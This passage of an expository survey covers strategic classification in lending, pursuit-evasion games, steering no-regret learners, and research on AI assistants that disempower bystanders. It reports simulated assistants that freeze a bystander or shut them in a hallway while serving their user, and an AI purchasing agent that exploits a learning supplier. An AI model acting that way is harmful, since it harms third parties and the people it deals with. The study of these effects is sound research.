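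The obvious remedies can fail. Podimata describes a 2019 model by Hu and colleagues in which the robust rule wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged group and wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged one. In that model, subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave everyone worse off. A lender could instead accept the same share of deserving people from each group, but *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that this doesn't guarantee a small gap in burden. The people it rejects from one group may be much further from the cutoff than those it rejects from the other.

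Fixed cutoffs also treat similar people very differently, and *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that they inherently do so. With the cutoff at 0.7, an applicant with p = 0.51 spends 0.95 and gets a loan, while one with p = 0.49 gives up because they would have to spend 1.05.

### Effort that makes better borrowers

The theorem assumes that effort changes only the score. Milli and colleagues grant that the burden might be acceptable if a rule led people to become better borrowers.

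Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study a model in which people who change their features end up with the same chance of a good outcome as people who had those features all along. Even then, they prove, the best gaming-proof rule is at least as accurate as the naive one. In lending, for example, applicants who improve just enough to reach the naive rule's cutoff have only even odds of repaying. The gaming-proof rule is stricter, so it rejects them, and those who still make the effort have to improve more, which makes them more likely to repay.

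In the lending example, when applicants make a real effort to improve, the lender's accuracy becomes 73% at a cutoff of 0.5 and 77% at 0.7, but the share of all applicants who would repay rises from 50% to 52% under either cutoff. At the higher cutoff, applicants with repayment probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 make the effort instead of those between 0.3 and 0.5, who stop trying.

A lender can do better by training its rule to anticipate applicants' improvement. In Shrivastava and colleagues' simulations on home-equity credit data, 35 applicants improved under a naive rule, 17 under a gaming-proof rule, and 47 under a rule that anticipated improvement. The rule that anticipated improvement also had the lowest error, 22%, compared with 38.9% for the naive rule and 32.5% for the gaming-proof rule. The theorem covers only the best possible rules, and trained rules can do worse. On law-school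 data, the trained gaming-proof rule had an error of 30%, compared with 5% for the naive rule.

A bigger problem is the assumption that copying good borrowers' features makes someone a good borrower. Paying off debt may do that, but holding the same number of credit cards probably doesn't. Podimata reports a 2020 result by Miller and colleagues that designing a rule to reward improvement and discourage gaming is equivalent to working out which features cause the outcome. Working out causes is much harder than predicting the outcome, and lenders can raise a cutoff without doing it.

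Even a lender that knows which changes are real has a difficult problem. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) sets the goal of approving as many good loans as possible, including loans to people who improve, while approving few bad ones. Podimata's survey describes work by Ahmadi and colleagues on a general version of this problem, which has efficient algorithms if the lender tolerates no bad loans. Allowing even a limited number makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) examine how to design a sequence of tests, each harder and better rewarded than the last, so that people who never game do better in the long run than people who never improve.

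### Other goals

Real lenders care more about profit than accuracy, but this alone doesn't help applicants. If a default costs a lender twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender wants only applicants whose true probability of repaying is above two thirds. In the example, guarding against gaming then raises the lender's cutoff from 0.67 to 0.87 and the burden from 0.49 to 1.08. Competition could lower both, since it reduces a firm's performative power.

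Some institutions have their own reasons to care about the burden they place on applicants. Milli and colleagues cite an aid organization after a natural disaster, where the people who qualify for aid are the least able to bear the burden of proving it. A university might also drop a standardized test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test does little to improve admissions decisions.

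Applicants' interests can also overlap with the lender's. Defaulting on a loan may harm the borrower for years, so some applicants who would have defaulted could be better off if the higher cutoff excludes them. Their benefit doesn't compensate the applicants who would have repaid but now pay more or can't get a loan.

Interests overlap much more when people want the prediction to be right. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, study systems such as recommenders, whose users adjust what they reveal about themselves to get better suggestions. In a test using data about 290 shoppers and 300 coats, with simulated user behavior, a classifier that anticipated these adjustments improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over a standard one. The system also had a reason to be open about how it worked, because informed users adjusted more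 helpfully. Levanon and Rosenfeld distinguish predictions made for people from predictions made about them. Most third parties are like a loan applicant, who wants approval whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Applicants who move first

Part of the burden in Milli and colleagues' model comes from the institution announcing a rule and sticking to it. If the lender in the example only needs a cutoff that it has no reason to change after seeing how people gamed it, any cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 works.

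*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) goes further and reverses the order, so that users move first and the platform responds. A platform that retrains every few hours is reacting to its users, and users who understand this can plan around it. Ride-hailing drivers have logged off together to create an apparent shortage, then logged back on once the pricing algorithm had raised fares.

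Zrnic and colleagues prove that in simple linear and logistic regression, both sides do at least as well when the people move first, and sometimes strictly better. One example is a linear model with a single feature, whose true weight and variance are both 1, and which everyone can inflate by up to 2. If the institution moves first, it protects itself by cutting the weight to 0.2. People then inflate the feature by the full 2 and gain 0.4 in their predicted outcome. If people move first and inflate the feature by m, the institution responds with a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so they gain m/(1 + m²), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at m = 1. People gain more while altering the feature half as much, and the institution's loss from gaming falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

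This result relies on restraint that individuals have little reason to show. The model treats the whole population as one player, but a single applicant can't affect the weight, so each would be tempted to inflate by 2 while the others held back. The institution's model also has no constant term, so it can't subtract an inflation that everyone shares. In the logistic version, only people who don't deserve a positive decision can alter their features, so the gains go to them. Zrnic and colleagues say that the effect of the reversed order on the population needs more study.

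### Secret and half-secret rules

Lenders often keep their scoring rules private, partly to prevent gaming. Hiding just the cutoff doesn't change much. Suppose the lender in the example uses a cutoff of 0.5 but says only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Cautious applicants will aim for 0.7. Those below 0.5 can't afford to reach it, so they don't try, and the lender rejects them. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 pay to reach 0.7, even though the lender would have accepted them at their original scores. Accuracy is 75% and the burden is 0.57, the same as with an open cutoff of 0.7, except that all the spending is unnecessary.

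Hiding which features matter can work better. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let an institution publish several possible rules and privately choose one. In their example, a firm says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for both or risk being tested on the other, while those who are good at both need little preparation.

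On artificial data, a naive rule was 62.9% accurate after people responded, and a fully public gaming-proof rule was 88.4% accurate. Publishing three possible rules raised accuracy to 99.2% with a lower social burden than the public rule. This exception to the trade-off arose because the institution could use only linear rules, which fit this data badly, and combining several possible rules let it draw a more complicated boundary. Under outcome-monotonic costs, every rule reduces to a cutoff, so the institution would have no such boundary to use.

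More secrecy isn't always better for the institution either. For any set of possible rules, adding another can only raise the burden. But when Hikri and Rosenfeld retrained the rules for each amount of secrecy, the burden in a second artificial dataset first fell and then rose moderately as secrecy increased. They suggest that regulators limit how much an institution may hide instead of requiring full disclosure.

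The applicants in these models all know the same list of possible rules and respond to it perfectly. Outside the models, people learn what they can about the rules. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Podimata describes work by Bechavod and colleagues in which people learn a hidden rule from their peers, and differences in what groups know can leave some groups less qualified than before. The field still has no standard model of what people know about a rule, and Podimata writes that it has yet to find a concrete application where its methods can be deployed and compared with others. The burden that real lenders impose by guarding against gaming is therefore still largely unmeasured.

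## What can someone do with a good model of an opponent?

The two sides in a chase want opposite things, whereas a lender can guard against gaming without being hostile to its applicants. In a pursuit-evasion game, one or more pursuers try to catch or keep track of one or more evaders, who try to get away. Rufus Isaacs set out the mathematical theory in 1965, and researchers now apply it to robots, aircraft and cybersecurity. The game is usually zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, the score may be the distance between the players, which the pursuer tries to reduce and the evader tries to increase.

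### Speed, agility and prediction

The faster side in a chase doesn't always win. *A Predictive Deep Learning Approach to Output Regulation* (Shivam, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2019) simulates a pursuer that moves like a fixed-wing aircraft, which is fast but can't turn sharply, and a slower evader that can change direction instantly. The evader heads for a fixed goal while the pursuer is far away. Once the pursuer is closer to the evader than its own turning radius, the evader cuts sideways, and the pursuer overshoots and has to circle back. With one pursuer, the gap repeatedly reopened to slightly more than twice the turning radius. With two, one closed in while the other was turning, and they kept the evader from reaching its goal.

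The pursuers steer by where they expect the evader to be a moment later. In one version, the researchers gave them a game-theory formula that predicted which way the evader would flee. The formula left out the evader's goal but was accurate enough for tracking. In another version, a neural network learned to predict the evader's direction from its past moves. This worked about as well, so observation was a good substitute for knowing the evader's strategy in advance. However, the simulated evader followed a fixed rule, which made its behavior easier to learn. Shivam and colleagues also note that training on a longer stretch of past behavior makes the pursuers slower to react to a sudden change. An evader who knew this could behave consistently for a while and then change its behavior.

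*A Sequential Game Framework for Target Tracking* (Leal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) simulated a tracker and an evader at sea who get only noisy readings of each other's direction. Each builds an imperfect model of the other and picks the move that does best against it. At every speed ratio, the tracker won more often this way than when it only tried to reduce uncertainty about the evader's position. The evader usually did better by fleeing in a straight line. But modeling the tracker helped it more when it was much slower, so a good model seems to be most useful to a player who would otherwise lose.

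In a zero-sum game, better prediction by one side harms the other by definition. But "zero-sum" is an assumption about what the players want, and it can be wrong. A police officer and a fleeing driver both want to avoid a crash, and a hiker who runs from a rescue drone wrongly believes that being found would be bad for them.

### How evaders defend themselves

One defense is to act randomly. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a penalty kick. Suppose the keeper saves every shot on the side they dive to and no others. If a kicker shoots left 60% of the time, a keeper who knows this can always dive left and save 60% of the shots. If the kicker chooses sides by tossing a coin, the keeper saves 50%, however good their model of the kicker is.

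Most people are bad at being random, though professional players have come close in some studies. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability is the only guaranteed way to avoid exploitation. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) beat human players using models that predict a person's next move from their recent ones. The program in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) instead modeled how people reason about their opponent, and it also beat most of the people it played.

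Another defense is to hide. The evader in Jammula, Rai and Yang (2019), *Active Adversarial Evader Tracking with a Probabilistic Pursuer*, knows where a tracking robot is and which way its camera points. It works out what the robot can see, then heads for a nearby spot that is out of view and far from the robot. The robot tracked this evader less successfully than it tracked one that moved at random, but its success rate was still above 45% in most simulated scenarios.

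Looking for an opponent can also give away the player who looks. A submarine's active sonar can detect quiet objects that passive sonar misses, but using it may reveal the submarine. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition*, build this into a chase. After the start, neither player knows where the other is until one of them pays to look, and each look reveals the positions to both. The pursuer tries to minimize, and the evader to maximize, a total that can be written in simplified form as

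J = E[distance² + pursuer's effort − evader's effort + O_p·N_p − O_e·N_e]

where the first three terms add up over the whole chase, N_p and N_e are the numbers of looks each player takes, and O_p and O_e are the costs per look.

Huang and Zhu prove that the less maneuverable player in a pursuit-evasion game prefers concealment. In their numerical examples, a pursuer that could observe the evader only a few times still did well by timing those observations carefully. But a less maneuverable evader could escape if it made itself hard enough to observe, and random disturbances to the players' movement also helped it. So limits on what a pursuer can observe matter most to evaders that can't outrun or outmaneuver it.

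The evader can also stay in plain sight and act like everyone else. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2021), in *Identity Concealment Games*, study a hostile player who has to reach a target while an opponent tries to work out whether they are hostile. For example, an attacker may try to overwhelm a server while passing for an ordinary client. The comparison is with an "average player", who behaves as the opponent expects a harmless person to behave and might reach the target by accident. The hostile player has to reach it every time, while keeping the following quantity as small as possible:

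KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(run) · ln[P(run) / Q(run)]

A run is one complete course of play. P gives the probability of each run with the hostile player, and Q gives it with the average player. After n runs, the chance that an average player would have produced behavior like the hostile player's is roughly exp(−n·KL(P‖Q)), where KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q.

If average players reach the target by accident with probability q, a hostile player who always reaches it can't get this quantity below ln(1/q). If q is one half, an average player has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. If q is 1%, even one success is suspicious. Imitation therefore works best when harmless people often do the same thing, and it becomes less effective with repetition.

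A hostile player benefits from knowing how the opponent reacts, but experimenting would reveal their hostility. Karabag and colleagues present an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal strategy just by watching the opponent deal with average players. Defending against a hidden attacker can burden bystanders. A server that can't tell attackers from clients may slow down or question everyone, and a harmless client with unusual habits may look more hostile than a careful attacker.

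### Herding

Running away can make an evader easier to control. In the simplest model of herding, a sheep runs directly away from a nearby dog, so the dog can send it north by standing to its south. This is steering in the sense used earlier, and it requires the dog to know only how the sheep will respond, not what it wants.

*Multi-Robot Cooperative Herding through Backstepping Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes robots that plan how to move a group of evaders into a goal region only by repelling them, while keeping them from colliding with each other. The evaders only react to the robots. *Planar Herding of Multiple Evaders with a Single Herder* (2025) addresses the harder case of one herder controlling several evaders.

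Unlike pursuit, herding needn't hurt those being herded. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (2026) cites work on barking drones that herd farm animals and on herding rhinos to protect them from poachers, though the same technique could drive rhinos toward the poachers. People are harder to herd than sheep because they can notice what is happening and stop reacting, as many drivers did after repeated encounters with the pushy car.

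### Two games, one method

Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. Suppose an AI purchasing agent buys from the same supplier every day, and the supplier ships either basic goods (L) or premium goods (R). In Game 1, the agent either haggles hard (T) or pays a fair price (B). In Game 2, the agent either accepts whatever arrives (T) or inspects the delivery (B), returning basic goods and paying a bonus of 1 for premium ones. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the supplier's second.

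| | Game 1, L | Game 1, R | Game 2, L | Game 2, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 3 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

In both games, the agent gets a higher payoff from T than from B, whatever the supplier does. A supplier who expects T ships basic goods, so without commitment the payoffs are (2, 1) in Game 1 and (1, 3) in Game 2.

Suppose the agent can commit to playing T on a fraction p of days, chosen at random. In Game 1, the supplier then earns an average of p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from basic goods and 4(1 − p) from premium goods. Premium goods are at least as good for the supplier as long as p is no more than 2/3. The agent earns 3 + p when premium goods arrive, so it chooses p = 2/3, which gives payoffs of about 3.67 for the agent and 1.33 for the supplier.

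In Game 2, basic goods earn the supplier 3p and premium goods earn 1 − p, so the supplier ships premium goods as long as p is at most 1/4. The agent again earns 3 + p, so at p = 1/4 the agent earns 3.25 and the supplier earns 0.75.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Always B | 3, 4 | 3, 1 |
| Agent's best commitment | 3.67, 1.33 | 3.25, 0.75 |

The agent's commitment advantage is how much better it does by committing than by not committing. It is also called the Stackelberg advantage, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A lender that publishes its rule before applicants respond uses the same kind of advantage, as does a car that never yields.

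The agent has the same power in both games and uses it the same way, to get premium goods. Who is harmed depends on the payoffs. In Game 1 both sides gain. In Game 2 the combined payoff stays at 4, so everything the agent gains comes from the supplier. The supplier gets 0.75, which is the most it can guarantee itself, so even an opponent trying only to hurt it couldn't leave it with less. The agent causes the same loss by maximizing its own payoff, without aiming to hurt the supplier.

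The baseline matters even in Game 1. The supplier gains 0.33 compared with no commitment, but it would have gained 3 if the agent had always paid the fair price, which would have lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.67. In Game 2, a supplier who had been getting away with shipping basic goods may have had no right to its original payoff of 3, so it could lose money without being wronged.

### How a learner makes commitment possible

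The supplier may not believe the agent's commitment, since on any given day the agent earns more from T. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the agent doesn't need to promise anything if the supplier learns from experience. The supplier responds to the agent's past choices, so the agent can influence it by repeatedly making the choice it would have promised.

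A no-regret learner is a player who adapts so that, over time, it does about as well as its best fixed action would have done. If the steerer plays a_t in round t, the learner plays b_t, and u is the learner's payoff, then its average regret after T rounds is

Regret = (1/T) · [max_b Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)]

A no-regret learner brings this down to zero or below as T grows, whatever the steerer does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard method called exponential weights, which is more likely to choose an action the higher that action's payoffs would have been so far. At one setting, with payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles every time its payoff would have been 1.

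Deng and colleagues prove that a steerer can get within any small margin of its commitment payoff against every no-regret learner. In Game 1, the agent would play T slightly less than two thirds of the time, say 65%. Premium goods then earn the supplier 1.40 a day and basic goods 1.35, so every day of basic goods costs the supplier 0.05 on average. A learner whose average regret goes to zero can make that mistake on only a vanishing share of days. The agent ends up with about 3.65 per day without knowing which algorithm the supplier uses, and it never has to adjust its play. (The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is pointless, in the sense that the others could always do at least as well.)

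They also show that a steerer can't average more than its commitment payoff against a no-regret learner with only two actions. So 3.67 and 3.25 are upper limits on the steerer's average payoff in the two games.

Having no regret doesn't protect the supplier in Game 2. At the agent's best commitment, the supplier earns 0.75. Shipping basic goods every day against the same inspections would have earned the same amount, so the supplier has no regret. But if it had shipped basic goods every day, the agent would have had no reason to keep inspecting, and the supplier would have earned 3. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, explain that regret compares the learner with a single fixed action against the same sequence of payoffs. It leaves out how the steerer would have behaved if the learner had stuck to that action.

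### What the steerer has to know

The agent needs to know the supplier's payoffs, but not the supplier's algorithm. If it misjudges the payoffs in Game 2 and plays T 30% of the time, basic goods earn the supplier 0.9 and premium goods 0.7. The supplier then ships basic goods, and the agent earns 0.3 instead of the 1 it would have earned without trying to steer the supplier.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a steerer can't, in general, discover these payoffs through play. In some games, even if the steerer has narrowed the learner's payoffs down to two possibilities, any method it tries will leave it well short of its commitment payoff against some no-regret learner in one of the two cases. The learner can hide its payoffs by accepting slightly less than it could have earned.

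Partial knowledge is often enough, though. If the steerer can estimate the learner's payoffs in a small share of the rounds, it can then commit to a strategy with a safety margin. In Game 2, a steerer unsure of the exact threshold could play T 20% of the time and settle for a payoff of 3.2. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimation works when the learner has two actions and always shifts toward the one with the higher payoff, and also when the steerer knows the learner's update rule and how fast the learner adjusts.

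Learning about an opponent by trial and error can be very slow. In one example from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment against a learner that uses a common type of no-regret algorithm grows exponentially with the number of actions. A good model of the opponent could also help in the setting of *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), where a steerer receives predictions about the learner's algorithm.

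Steering several learners at once is also harder. The guarantee from Deng and colleagues covers one learner, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the steerer gets less than its usual commitment payoff.

### Taking more than the commitment payoff

When a learner has three or more actions, a steerer can sometimes do better than any fixed commitment. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the learner chooses among Left, Middle and Right, and the steerer's best fixed commitment gives it a payoff of 0. The steerer does better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second.

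While the steerer plays Top, Left gives the learner slightly more than 0 per round, Right gives 0, and Middle loses 1. When the steerer switches to Bottom halfway through, Left starts losing 1 per round, and Left's running total soon drops below zero. Middle now gains 1 per round, but it needs the whole second half to make up for its earlier losses. A learner that follows the running totals therefore switches to Right, which gives the learner 0 and the steerer 2 per round. Over the whole game, the steerer averages about 1 per round and the learner about 0. The learner would have averaged the same under the best commitment, but here it misses the chance to earn 1 per round by playing Middle in the second half.

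A no-swap-regret learner has a stronger guarantee and avoids this trap. It does about as well as if it had replaced each action with the best alternative for the rounds in which it played that action, so it would learn that Middle beats Right in the rounds where it plays Right. No steerer can average more than its commitment payoff against such a learner, and Hartline describes a general way to turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. The stronger guarantee wouldn't help the supplier in Game 2, because it is the same as the ordinary no-regret guarantee when there are only two actions. It can also make the learner easier to figure out. In the 2023 example where finding the best commitment took exponentially many rounds, it took far fewer against a no-swap-regret learner.

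Working out how to get the most out of a learner can be hard, even for a steerer who knows the learner's payoffs and exact update rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that for a broad class of learners, no efficient method can always come close to the best possible result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This protects learners from perfect exploitation in the hardest games, but not in games as small as the two above, where finding the best commitment takes a few lines of algebra.

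In a zero-sum game, commitment brings no advantage over ordinary good play, and a steerer's average gain from exploiting a no-regret learner shrinks to zero over time, though the total gain can still grow. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a steerer who knows the update rule can collect a total surplus on the order of √T over T rounds from a learner that adjusts at the standard rate. Over 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 units, or 0.01 per round. Some of the surplus comes from the time the learner takes to give up bad actions. In games like the penalty kick, where neither dive is a bad action, the kicker can profit by alternating so that the keeper is always adjusting to the last change. *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, by the same researchers, finds that errors in the learner's information don't reliably prevent this.

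### Paying learners to do better

A steerer can also use its power to help the people it steers. In a stag hunt, two hunters who work together can catch a stag worth 3 to each. A hunter acting alone can catch a hare worth 2, but gets 0 from hunting a stag. Two learners who start wary of each other may settle on hares, even though both would prefer the stag.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) adds a mediator that watches the players and can pay them. In the example, it could offer 0.1 to anyone who hunts a stag, plus 2 more if their partner hunts hares. Hunting a stag then pays 3.1 if the partner does the same and 2.1 if not, so it beats hunting a hare either way. Once both players hunt the stag, the mediator pays each of them only the 0.1.

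The mediator can shrink even the bonus over time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that in games like this one, the average payment can fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so playing 10,000 times as many rounds cuts it to a tenth. The total still has to grow, because any fixed budget fails if the game goes on long enough. In games with several stages, a mediator that sees only the moves players actually make must also be able to offer larger payments in a single round.

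The theorem covers any outcome in which each player's fixed action is the best response to the others', whether or not that outcome is good for the players. With the same numbers, a mediator could get two successful stag hunters to go back to hunting hares, which is worse for them, by offering each 0.1 for hunting hares, plus 1 more if the partner hunts a stag.

### From learners to people

Several steps from these models to real people remain unproven. One is the assumption that people learn with no regret, as the theorems require. Hartline calls this a lower bound on rationality, because a player who always responds perfectly also meets it. The assumption is modest, but people may still fail to meet it, and the steering theorems provide no evidence that they do meet it. Someone who fails to meet it could be easier to exploit than the theorems suggest, or too erratic or stubborn to steer.

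The theorems also describe long-run averages, but many people deal with a system only once or a few times, like a tenant who bargains over the rent once a year. Suppose the supplier in Game 2 uses exponential weights tuned for 10,000 days, and the agent plays T 20% of the time. The regret bound Hartline gives still allows the supplier to ship basic goods on up to a quarter of those days.

There is some evidence that models of people can be used to steer them. CSIRO's *AIs influence on human decision making* summarizes experiments in which Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan built artificial opponents from models of how people make choices. In three laboratory tasks, these opponents pushed people's choices toward a target. The driving experiments described earlier also suggest that such steering is possible. But these were controlled experiments in which the researchers chose the task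 and largely set the rewards.

Outside the laboratory, a steerer has to estimate what people want, and a table of payoffs may leave out some of their options. A supplier who feels cheated can stop selling to the agent, warn other suppliers, or refuse a profitable deal out of anger. It is also unknown how many real dealings resemble Game 1 and how many resemble Game 2, so the theorems don't show how often steering harms its targets.

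## Does helping one user take options away from bystanders?

The steerers in these games try to get something from the people they steer. An AI assistant can also get in the way of someone it isn't trying to influence, by rearranging things to suit its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and good time slots for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work, though the assistant isn't trying to hinder them. The paper calls the team's loss bystander disempowerment. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the assistant has direct alignment without social alignment.

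### What a person's actions can change

An assistant usually doesn't know what bystanders want, so Yang and colleagues use a measure that doesn't refer to goals. Empowerment is how much a person's own actions determine their future situation. It is the mutual information, in bits, between what the person does (A) and the state they are in some steps later (S′):

E = I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the person's later state before their actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is therefore high when different actions reliably lead to different states.

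Suppose someone on a grid chooses at random between standing still and stepping in one of four directions. If all four neighboring squares are free, the five moves have five different results, and empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. With a box on one side, two of the moves leave the person in the same place, and empowerment falls to 1.92 bits. With boxes on three sides it is 0.72 bits, and with boxes on all four it is zero. It would also be zero if a machine carried the person to a random square whatever they did. The person could still end up anywhere, but their choice of move would have no effect on where, so measures that only count reachable states can miss this loss.

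Researchers introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its environment, and later used it as a reward that encourages AI agents to explore. More recently, some have trained assistants to maximize a person's empowerment, because an assistant can then keep many options open for its user without guessing which one the user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. This work usually involves one assistant and one person.

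To include a bystander, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps counting slightly less. Call the total J_B(π) when the assistant follows policy π. Disempowerment is the fall in this total relative to a reference assistant:

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

### When losses outweigh gains

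Their theorem concerns what they call local tradeoff actions. Compared with what the reference assistant would have done, such an action raises the user's empowerment from then on by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference would, added up over the situations it meets. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does. The bystander is disempowered whenever

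η · δ_B > ε

For example, if the assistant takes four extra tradeoff actions and the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits from each, the bystander loses at least 2 bits in total. If the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

The theorem is close to bookkeeping. Its inequality doesn't include the user's gain, δ_U, so it can't show that helping a user tends to hurt bystanders. It gives a condition designers could check for, but only experiments can show how often real or simulated assistants meet it.

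### Boxes in a hallway

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called Disempower-Grid, in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a path-planning rule toward a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error. The simplest version of the assistant can only push a box next to it. Some versions can also pull boxes, while others have no body and can move any box on the grid. The most powerful can freeze the bystander for four steps.

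The researchers generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids and compared four levels of capability and two objectives. They rewarded the assistant either for the user's empowerment (empowerment maximization) or for making the user likely to reach their goal (goal inference). Depending on the capability level and objective, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts.

The assistant that could freeze people disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts under goal inference, the highest rate of any assistant. Under empowerment maximization it did so in only 27%, and no weaker assistant had a lower rate. Harm therefore didn't rise steadily with capability. Yang and colleagues suggest that with the right objective, a more capable assistant can help its user with less damage to others.

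Empowerment maximization can still be unsafe. In one layout, an assistant trained only to maximize the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. The formula suggests this happens because a moving bystander makes the results of the user's actions less predictable, which raises the second term.

Most of the harm was less direct than freezing. In a layout with a narrow hallway, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. The assistant then left the box there because its objective gave it no reason to pull the box back. An assistant that could push but not pull helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Assistants with a body can also block the way themselves, and those without one can close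 off a hallway from anywhere on the grid.

An assistant can also do harm by omission. An assistant that acts at random sometimes knocks a box out of the bystander's way. A trained assistant that ignores the box because moving it wouldn't help the user leaves the bystander with fewer options than the random assistant would.

To see whether the harm came from the user and the bystander wanting the same thing, Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the goal and a key that people had to collect first. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The harm persisted when the user and the bystander had different goals, because both needed the hallway.

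### Serving the bystander too

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy in the 106 affected layouts by having the assistant maximize the plain sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest.

But with the remedy, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant devoted to them alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. In one layout that the researchers examined separately, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user there lost only part of the help. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up only about 2% above its level with a random assistant, so the remedy mostly prevented a loss.

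The plain sum is only one possible choice of weights. *Be Considerate* (2021) described agents whose concern for others could range from none to complete selflessness, and Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), give extra protection to whoever has the least power. For any such objective, the assistant must know who is nearby and what they can do, which Yang and colleagues expect to be difficult when there are many bystanders.

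### How far the result reaches

A random assistant is an odd standard of comparison, because in most places the alternative to an AI assistant is no assistant at all, and bystanders have no claim to one that pushes boxes at random. Under the definition, an assistant that never touched anything could count as disempowering a bystander who was as free as before it arrived. The definition can also miss harm, since an assistant that often closes a hallway looks harmless if random pushing would close it slightly more often.

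The layouts also make disempowerment more likely. The program that generates them boxes the user in at the start and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so moving boxes can help the user a lot and hurt the bystander a lot. On a grid of 25 squares, a single box can cut off much of the space. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment depends on a bottleneck, such as a hallway that fits only one person at a time. The range of 27% to 96% is good evidence that the harm is easy to produce under these conditions, but it isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a hospital or an office.

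The published measurement also differs from the definition. The definition concerns what the bystander's actions achieve given how the assistant actually behaves. The published procedure has the bystander make one move, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random, and records where the bystander ends up. It therefore measures how the assistant has left the grid but misses how it would respond to the bystander. An assistant that always cleared the hallway when the bystander approached would get no credit until it had moved the box. Some randomness is hard to avoid, because the actions of a person who always takes the shortest path vary so little that there is almost no mutual information to measure.

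The simulated bystanders don't learn how the assistant behaves or work around it, a simplification that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Real people might ask for the box back or move it themselves, much as drivers learned to get around the pushy car. They might also stop trying to use the hallway, which would make the loss last longer.

### Options that nobody wanted

If the bystander didn't want to go down the hallway, blocking it may not have harmed them. Philip Pettit's *The instability of freedom as noninterference* contrasts two views on whether losing an unwanted option makes a person less free. Thomas Hobbes held that a person chooses freely as long as the option they prefer is open. Isaiah Berlin held that every option has to be open, including the ones the person doesn't want, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave.

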